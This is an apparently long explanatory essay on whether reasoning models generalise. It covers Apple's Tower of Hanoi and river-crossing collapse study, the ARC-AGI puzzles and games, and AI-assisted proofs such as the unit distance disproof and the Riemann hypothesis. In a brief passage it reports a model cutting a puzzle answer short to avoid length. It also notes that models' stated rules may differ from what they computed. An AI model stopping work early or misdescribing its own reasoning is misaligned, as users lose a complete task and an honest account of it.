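In a checkers puzzle, n red and n blue pieces swap sides along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In the river crossing, n actors and their agents, one each, share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The last puzzle was blocksworld.

The researchers tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and compared the first two with versions that do not reason at length. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The versions without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, with fewer tokens, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was nearly perfect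 with five discs (31 moves) but began to fail at eight (255 moves). It couldn't solve the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and typically made its first mistake around the fourth move.

The models' reasoning at first grew longer as the puzzles got larger, but it became shorter as accuracy approached zero, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. This decline was strongest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues took this decline as a sign of an inherent limit on how reasoning models scale their reasoning with difficulty.

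They also put a solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same sizes as before. This is weaker evidence against the models for the checkers puzzle, because the algorithm there tries every legal move and backtracks when it gets stuck, so the models still had to search for the right moves. For the Tower of Hanoi, the algorithm determines every move, so those failures must have come from carrying it out.

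Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, argued in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that even the latest reasoning models could not reliably reason beyond their training distribution. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* argued that the study overlooked mundane explanations in favour of the grand hypothesis it was testing.

### Output length and impossible crossings

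*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, offered two such explanations. One is that the solutions are too long to write down. At about ten tokens per move, their lengths are as follows.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
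| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A model with a limit of 64,000 tokens can't list the moves for 13 discs, and the list for 15 would take five times the limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 discs from the revised version of their paper. But the collapse began at seven or eight discs, where the list takes up at most about 4% of the limit.

Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. This could explain why the reasoning got shorter, but not why the models made wrong moves, since stopping early doesn't itself produce a wrong move. With eight discs, the first illegal or incorrect move typically came around move 40 or 50.

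The objection about the river crossing is stronger. Shojaee and colleagues originally included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution, and counted every answer to them as a failure. They removed these puzzles in the revised version. They make the fair but limited reply that their finding still holds because most models already failed with three pairs.

The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, though. With a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so everybody always stays with their own agent. A hundred pairs then need 197 crossings but almost no planning, while three pairs with a boat for two need only 11 crossings but must plan them carefully. The Decoder reports that researchers at the Spanish centre CSIC-UPM repeated the experiments and largely confirmed Apple's observations but disputed its interpretation.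 The models they tested still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, but solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the researchers used only solvable puzzles.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are standard and probably in the training data. Writing a famous program shows that a model knows the method, or at least remembers it, and listing thousands of moves tests whether it can follow the method without a mistake, but neither task shows whether it could have discovered the method.

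### Small errors or failed reasoning

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested whether slips alone could produce the collapse. They labelled ten discs in random order, so that a memorised solution would not work, and asked for the first c moves. The prompt included a rule for finding which disc to move: write the move number in binary and find the position of the last 1, counting from the right. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, so the third disc moves. Accuracy still collapsed, even though the models did not have to work out the solution themselves.

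Their explanation is that attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and that these small errors add up until they tip the model into a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is above 99.9% at 31 moves, 63% at 100, 14% at 255 and 1% at 1,023. If the error rate per move were constant and accuracy were still 63% at 100 moves, it would be 87% at 31. The formula therefore produces the pattern Apple saw, near-perfect results followed by a steep fall, without any change in how the model reasons.

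It fitted most of their results from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. (Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.) A good fit to a falling curve does not prove the mechanism, and another assumption about how errors accumulate fitted about as well. But the explanation also suggested a remedy, which was to label each digit in a multiplication so that attention could find the right one more easily. When the prompt had Gemini Flash add these labels, it outperformed the stronger Pro model without them.

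Shojaee and colleagues at Apple ran DeepSeek-R1 with random token sampling switched off, and its performance still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. This rules out unlucky sampling as the cause, but not errors from noise in the attention calculation, which remains even when the model always picks its most probable token.

Noise can't explain everything, however. Claude sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. If only the number of moves mattered, it should have got equally far in both. Raju and Netrapalli found something similar with Gemini Pro, whose errors in ordinary addition didn't fit their formula at all until the prompt forced the model to use one fixed method. They suspect that the model switches methods as the numbers get longer, and Claude may have done the same as the towers got taller.

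Models' failures on long puzzles clearly don't come from an inability to carry out single steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by splitting it into single steps. To have even a 50% chance of finishing without a mistake, such a system can get only about one move in 1.5 million wrong. A surrounding program did the splitting, so the whole system solved the puzzle, not the model alone. *LEAD* (2026) divides the task similarly, supplies the strategy, and has the model write each move and the resulting position, so researchers can tell whether the model chose the wrong move or recorded the position incorrectly.

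The collapse has reappeared in other models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen Plus on nine puzzles, and reports that they fail sharply when the Tower of Hanoi gets too long for them to track. None of these experiments included GPT-5.5 or its successors, which Sébastien Bubeck says are free of the problem. OpenAI could settle the matter by rerunning the tests on those models and publishing the results, which would cost little.

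Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory found results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. That seems the right way to read the Apple study. It is good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in one go, which is a serious practical weakness, but it provides little evidence about which procedures a transformer can learn.

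### Puzzles designed to be new

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles for the third kind of test, in which the problem itself should be new. Each puzzle has its own rule for turning one coloured grid into another, so practice on one should help little with the next. This fits his view that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills.

For years, programs did poorly on the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1. In a 2020 contest, the winning program solved about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations, and four years later GPT-4o on its own scored 5%. Then OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a cost limit of $10,000 and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but not on the test puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) maintains in *ARC-AGI-3*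 that models without a chain of thought still do badly on ARC-AGI-1.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle. A typical puzzle takes a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The winner of the 2025 contest, in which programs run offline on limited hardware, scored 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner in December 2026 scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%. Large commercial models, which run without those restrictions, had reached that level months earlier.

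These are some of the 2026 scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Month | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
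| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The best models from three companies all score exactly 98.5% on the oldest set, perhaps because the remaining puzzles are ambiguous or faulty. The last column comes from a very different kind of test.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player must work them out by playing. The designers avoided words, numbers and resemblances to existing games, and they rejected any level that random play solved more than once in 10,000 tries.

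The score depends on the number of actions. If a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. The test stops the model at that point. Later levels count for more, and unfinished ones count as zero. A low score can therefore mean that a model failed to work out the game or that it took many more actions than the person.

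The ARC Prize Foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished all its levels, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of human play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

At the launch, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6, although the same models were doing well on ARC-AGI-2. Part of the failure came from the harness, the program that connects the model to the game, so the low scores were weaker evidence for the narrowness claim than they first seemed. OpenAI found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol kept only its past moves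 and short notes, and had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much output.

OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair if every customer can use them and testers report them along with the cost. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning makes the comparison with them less fair.

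In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 had scored 7.8% under standard conditions two months earlier, so preserving reasoning can't account for the whole rise. In a run with preserved reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote notes in its own compact notation, recording where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

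Running the model cost much more than paying a person. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each one they completed. Smaller systems are reducing this difference in cost. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for a system using an open Qwen model, which ran for nine hours on a single graphics card. The system saves confirmed and rejected rules in files that remain available when its context fills up, and it does not train on the test games.

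Some models that do well on ARC-AGI-2 score almost nothing on the games. Inkling 2 Small, for example, gets 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on the games. Unless the harness again caused the low scores, a model can evidently be good at inferring rules from given examples without being good at finding out which examples to collect. This is a kind of narrowness, but larger models have both skills, so it is a limit of particular models.

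### Right answers from the wrong rule

A puzzle's examples may fit rules other than the one its author intended. Suppose the intended rule is to keep the topmost object, and in every example this object also has the lowest colour number. "Keep the object with the lowest number" then gives the same answers. A model that receives the grids as text gets numbers where people see colours, so this shortcut would be natural for it.

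Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles about basic ideas such as "inside" and "above", to find the shortcuts that Quanta Magazine described. The researchers asked for the rule as well as the answer. When given the grids as text, the best models matched people in accuracy, but their stated rules captured the intended idea less often. When given images, the models were much less accurate, though they often stated a good rule and then failed to apply it. Judging by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate the models' abilities with text and underestimate them with images.

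The method assumes that the rule a model states is the one it used to produce the answer, but a model's explanation doesn't always match its computation. A model might use the intended rule and describe it badly, or use a shortcut and state the intended rule. A more direct test is to add a grid on which the intended rule and the shortcut give different answers.

Psychologists have long used such tests on animals. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell recommends adapting methods from research on babies and animals, and cites Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out correct answers with his hoof, but only when he could see someone who knew the answer. He was reacting to tiny movements of that person's head, which thousands more correct answers would not have revealed.

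### When developers train on similar puzzles

Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising them, but developers can still train it on puzzles of the same kind. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a model generates new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of puzzles, the secret test contains little that is really new to the model.

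The foundation believes that this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, deliberately or not. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC uses these colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material, though this doesn't establish how much that material contributed to its score.

Such practice matters less when the puzzles are more varied. Suppose every puzzle applies three operations in a row, each chosen from the same 50. That gives 50³ = 125,000 combinations, and a million random practice puzzles would include each about eight times. A model could then score nearly 100% on secret puzzles by recognising combinations it had practised. With five operations there are 312.5 million combinations, and a million practice puzzles would cover at most about 0.3% of them. A high score would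 then require putting familiar operations together in new ways.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the secret games different from the 25 public ones because it had seen that a system's score on games it was tuned for can reveal little about how it will do on unfamiliar ones. With a harness that other researchers had built around three public games, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a purpose-built system that reported 100% on the public games in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the same games that month with the official harness.

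GPT-6 Astra's score on the secret games is therefore much better evidence that it can adapt to something new. However, OpenAI could still have trained it on thousands of generated games of the same general type. The company knew about its low scores by July at the latest, five weeks before GPT-6 came out, and outsiders can't tell what the model was trained on. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not general intelligence, pointing out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

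Even if the model practiced heavily on this format, its score shows that it can work out the rules of new games within it, so the format is not a limit of the architecture. But after such practice, the score would not show how the model would do on the next unfamiliar kind of problem. The ARC Prize Foundation argued in spring 2026 that models reason well only where they have enough knowledge and a reliable way to check answers, whereas human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of the subject. This overstates the difference, since people also reason much better about things they know, but the part about models is a testable claim about training.

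The clearest evidence would come from a model's first encounter with a new kind of problem, before its developers have had time to prepare for it. The scores below 1% in March were meant to provide this evidence, but the harness made them unreliable. OpenAI also cites GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ends. The model can't have memorised that game, although there is plenty of advice online about the first *Slay the Spire*.

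## What the solved mathematical problems show

An open problem tests a model on something its training data could not have contained, provided that no solution already exists. Many of the first AI "solutions" to Erdős's problems were answers that a model had found in the literature, as Gowers (2026) recalls in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*. Scientific American describes one case in which Google's Gemini found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that had solved the problem without anyone noticing.

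For a challenge called First Proof in February 2026, mathematicians chose ten research questions that were unlikely to have appeared in training data. Quanta Magazine reports that AI models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. The famous problems that models solved later in the year are better evidence, because experts had worked on them for decades and had often expected the opposite answers.

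### Six results

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős raised it in 1946 and believed the number could grow only slightly faster than n. In May, an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt and that people then improved the presentation with OpenAI's Codex. Alon, Bloom and their seven coauthors checked and simplified the proof by hand. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system trained specifically for mathematics, in a statement quoted in Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*.

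In August, an OpenAI model constructed the first non-sofic group. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rearrangements of five objects. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table almost perfectly. Gowers writes that mathematicians had already published several proposals for constructing a non-sofic group, so the model may have had leads to follow.

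In October, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and both companies supplied proofs in Lean, the proof-checking program. Anthropic says that the text of its paper is primarily AI-generated and that humans understand "some parts" of it. Computational Complexity reports that OpenAI will study its proof with Ryan Williams and with Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who introduced the hypothesis in 1999.

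In early November, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The system ran a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The proof passed a formal check in Lean, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through and understood it.

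The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. It limits the error in a simple estimate of the number of primes below n. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts that limit at about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 10^20, the estimate is off by at most roughly 10^10, out of about 2.2 × 10^18 primes. An earlier AI result had limited the error only to about n^(7/8), or 3 × 10^17 in this example.

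Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, says that Levent Alpöge worked on the Riemann proof with Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Two independent tools confirmed that the Lean code proves the right statement. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes compiling all 175,187 files and finding that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checking program also accepted the proof.

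Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix is not bounded by any polynomial in n.

The unit distance proof is the clearest evidence of what a model can do alone, because the model produced it in one attempt and people checked it afterwards. The Riemann proof is more impressive, but it came from a model, an expert and a proof checker working together for months.

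### How the unit distance proof works

Erdős started from a square grid. Two grid points that differ by a steps across and b steps up are √(a² + b²) apart. He therefore looked for a number m that is a sum of two squares in many ways, and then shrank the grid so that points √m apart became 1 apart. For m = 65, a point well inside the grid has 16 neighbours at this distance, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², and swapping the two numbers or changing their signs gives eight neighbours for each sum.

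To see where such numbers come from, treat the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. The primes 5 and 13 then have factors, since 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor of each gives

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i,

which are the two ways of writing 65. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours.

| m | Prime factors | Neighbours at distance √m |
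|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5, 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5, 13, 17 | 32 |
| 32,045 | 5, 13, 17, 29 | 64 |

But the grid needs a number of points roughly proportional to m, so each doubling multiplies the number of points by a larger prime than the one before. The number of unit distances grows like n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant, and the exponent slowly falls towards 1.

The AI proof replaces the numbers a + bi with larger number systems, called number fields. The degree of a field is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers, so the numbers a + bi, where a and b are fractions, form a field of degree 2. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors instead of one pair. If each pair has k + 1 options, that prime gives (k + 1)^f combinations.

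These factors are ideals, a generalisation of numbers, and they fall into h classes. At least one class contains at least (k + 1)^f / h of the combinations. Comparing the members of that class gives equally many numbers u with absolute value 1. For each u, the points x and x + u are exactly one unit apart.

A number in such a field corresponds to a point with f complex coordinates. The proof takes all suitable points in a bounded region and keeps only one coordinate of each, which places them in the plane. Since u has absolute value 1 in every coordinate, the pairs remain one unit apart. The result is at most C^f points and at least ½(BC)^f pairs at distance 1, where B and C are constants greater than 1. As f grows, the exponent therefore stays at or above

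1 + log B / log C,

up to a vanishing correction, whereas Erdős's exponent sinks back towards 1.

B and C stay constant only if neither h nor the discriminant, which measures how thinly the field's whole numbers are spread, grows too fast as f increases. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that some infinite sequences of fields meet this condition. Alon and colleagues work out an example in which the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10^−38. This guarantees twice as many unit distances as points only once n has about 10^37 digits, but it refutes the conjecture, which says that the exponent's excess over 1 shrinks to zero as n grows.

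### Old parts and a new step

Nearly every part of this proof had a precedent. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes, though they needed only one number and this proof needs many. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had constructed sequences of fields in which infinitely many primes split. Coding theorists had used points from such fields in high-dimensional spaces. The new step was to let the degree grow without limit in a problem about the plane, while keeping the region and the primes fixed.

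Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, explains why this step was hard to see. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one field and take larger and larger regions. This gives essentially Erdős's bound for every field, so it gives no reason to think that changing the field could help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of increasing the degree, but calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

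Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same experts would have found the counterexample if somebody had gathered them a month earlier to look for one. But nobody had a reason to do that, because most experts believed the conjecture. Her claim is plausible but hard to test, since those experts already knew that a counterexample existed when they studied it. Sawin later found a simplification that needs only one prime where the model had used several.

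The proof rules out the strictest version of the retrieval theory, in which models only adapt whole solutions. It is still compatible with a looser version, in which models combine retrieved methods. Even if the looser version is correct, the model had to identify a familiar construction that could work in an unfamiliar regime and do the calculation that showed it did.

### Knowledge, speed and judgement

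Gowers, one of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The first hint for the unit distance problem would be to look for a counterexample. That hint takes one bit to write down, but it was worth more because it contradicted what most experts believed. Sawin suggested a later hint, which would be to try fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. Gowers guesses that the whole series is fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on the related problem of distinct distances.

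Someone who lacks a k-bit hint can try all 2^k possible hints. A machine that tests a million ideas in the time a person tests one therefore needs about 20 fewer bits of hints. Making it another thousand times faster saves only ten more bits. Speed helps greatly with proofs that need few bits of hints, but makes little difference to proofs that need hundreds.

In his August essay, Gowers notes that the most famous AI results up to then were examples and counterexamples, which he attributes to AI's wide knowledge and fast trial and error. He doubts that the logical form of a problem matters much, because mathematicians look for examples in almost every proof. Whether an example counts as a counterexample depends on what people believed before it was found. He thinks few experts had firmly believed that every group is sofic, so he calls the non-sofic group a first example rather than a counterexample.

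One of the results announced in August was about how many networks it takes to connect every pair among n people if no network may contain a triangle. Gowers had worked on this question himself. Repeatedly splitting people into two groups and connecting the groups takes about log₂ n networks, or 20 for a million people. Splitting them into five groups each time takes 18, with nine splits and two networks per split. Two are enough because a pentagon and the five-pointed star inside it together connect every pair of five points, and neither contains a triangle. OpenAI's model proved that, for large enough n, the number of networks needed is smaller than any fixed multiple of log n. Gowers had weakly expected this, so for him it was another example rather than a counterexample.

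Gowers lists eight ways to look for an example. Testing standard examples or picking one at random suits a machine with broad knowledge that can make many failed attempts. Other methods depend more on judgement, such as leaving parts of an object undefined until the argument shows what they must be. Gowers calls the ability to tell a promising direction from a dead end a "nose", and he found it lacking in GPT-5.6 Pro. He often got a reply claiming that his question had been reduced to a narrower one. These replies sounded promising at first, but after five of them there had been no progress.

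He gives two reasons why more scaling might not produce this ability. Published proofs leave out the failed attempts, so models are trained on few examples of how to choose a direction. A model that can search very fast also gains less from learning which attempts to skip. But he expects models to gain this ability, probably quite soon, and suggests that training could penalise them for exploring too many dead ends. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* rightly objects to coverage that portrayed him as a sceptic.

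Gowers would also take it as a sign that models had reached human level on a much wider range of problems if they started to prove theorems by methods that are new and surprising, hard to find by accident, and natural in hindsight. His example is the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose from an n-dimensional grid, with three positions in each direction, so that no three lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). A short argument with polynomials reduced the best upper bound from slightly below 3^n to about 2.76^n, and other mathematicians quickly began to use the method.

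### The autumn results against this criterion

The pattern that Gowers described in August ended in November. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP are theorems about all objects of a kind, so none of them could be proved by finding one strange example. These results don't yet meet his criterion, which is about methods.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was surprising. It is an existence result, since one fast algorithm is enough to refute the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) prints an unpublished note from about two years earlier on why people believed two related conjectures, which have also since been refuted. The reasons were many people's failed searches for faster algorithms and the author's own opinion.

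The refutation is also becoming easier to understand. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026) reported a simpler one after a month in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Simpler proofs make a method look natural in hindsight. But a simple proof can still be a clever use of known techniques, so showing how new the method is would also require comparing it with earlier algorithms.

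Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), outlines the proof. The irregularities in the distribution of the primes behave like a sum of waves, one for each nontrivial zero of Riemann's zeta function. If a zero has real part b, its wave grows like x^b, and the hypothesis is that b is always ½. The proof constructs weighted sums over primes and shows that they stay below roughly √x on stretches that begin arbitrarily far out. A zero with b above ½ would contradict this bound. Every zero with b below ½ has a mirror image with b above ½, so the bound rules those out too.

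Those last two steps are well understood. The hard part is proving the bound, which the proof does with existing tools from several parts of number theory. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio sees most of the last 50 years of number theory in the argument. Terence Tao's first impression was similar, and he considered the proof the least digested of three AI-assisted results announced that day. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

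Although the proof doesn't yet look natural, it prompted follow-up work at once, as the cap-set proof did. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Lean code from 17 million lines to about 300,000. Rubinstein had models write a 265-page account, which reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements but doesn't prove them outright. Within ten days, the company Axiom extended the method to whole families of number fields, though its result still depends on three published theorems.

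Alpöge thinks the main lesson is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. If so, the proof may have relied on enormous effort when a better definition would have made it short. This would fit Gowers's suspicion that models can use methods that would be too inefficient for a person. But people's first proofs are often clumsy too, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to distill the ideas.

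Tristan Buckmaster called the September results in fluid dynamics a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", as De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *After Math*. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks the Riemann proof might be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's Move 37. Deep Blue won by examining huge numbers of positions, while Go players studied Move 37 and learned from it. Move 37 will be the better comparison if mathematicians find a method in the Riemann proof that they use elsewhere. None of the autumn results clearly meets Gowers's criterion yet, but the evidence is much closer to it than it was in August.

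### Doubts about novelty and doubts about understanding

Sceptics have a reasonable case about novelty, at least for the results up to September. Schneier on Security argued in August that AI had not yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. Nature's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* likewise found that the systems were mostly reusing techniques from the literature. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, accuse AI companies of marketing mathematical results as breakthroughs that experts later found to be less novel.

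The unit distance proof partly supports this criticism. Wood complains that the AI-written paper doesn't properly credit closely related earlier ideas, which could make it look more original than it is. But Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". The proof may be less original than its publicity suggested and still be better than most of what mathematicians publish. The sceptics have a stronger case when they say that models haven't produced a new theory, though Schneier on Security expected that to change sooner rather than later.

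Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026). They argue that proofs should be intelligible and shareable, so that readers can grasp the ideas and check the argument without having to trust anyone. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, estimates that just reading the 17 million lines would take more than 13 working years. She also quotes Jordan Ellenberg, who had helped solve the cap-set problem. A year before the Riemann proof, he said of a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis, "I just don't care that that exists," and said that it would not count as a proof for him.

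This is a good argument about what mathematicians should value, but it doesn't support the narrowness claim, which is about what reasoning a model can reach. An argument can be valid even if nobody understands it. If anything, a correct proof that people can't follow suggests that the model's range extends beyond theirs in some way. However, the lack of understanding does make novelty harder to judge. Until experts understand how the crucial bound in the Riemann proof works, they can't tell whether it contains a new idea or a very long combination of old ones.

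### The failures that nobody reports

A list of solved problems doesn't include the problems models failed to solve. Tao told Quanta Magazine in April that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Daniel Litt writes in the *Remarks* that the best autonomous results came from going through entire lists of problems and solving some of them. OpenAI's 377 results would be a 38% success rate if its models had tried 1,000 problems, but under 4% if they had tried 10,000.

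A few projects do report every attempt. Tao and three colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. In this Google DeepMind system, Gemini writes programs and improves them by repeated selection. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight. But the team chose the problems, so these figures can't be taken as a success rate for mathematics in general.

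The missing failures matter more for some versions of the narrowness claim than for others. One clear success refutes the claim that a transformer can't do a certain kind of reasoning, no matter how many failures preceded it. But a list of successes is weak evidence against the claim that models are good at only a few kinds of problems, since the list may contain only those kinds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that before this proof one could ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easier for it. The proof is the best answer to that worry, because people had named the problem in advance. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters a week before the proof still did not expect one until 2035. Anthropic had also published a failed attempt by Claude that summer, as Schneier on Security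 noted in August. The proof followed within about three months, so that failure was not a sign of a fixed limit.

### Fields without a proof checker

A system that makes many attempts needs a reliable way to recognise the successful ones. Suppose a model writes 10,000 arguments, of which 100 are correct. A perfect checker would accept only those 100. A good human judge who accepts 95% of the correct arguments and 5% of the wrong ones would accept 95 correct and 495 wrong, so about one accepted argument in six would be correct. The model could therefore be far less useful with the human judge, even though it is equally good at finding correct arguments.

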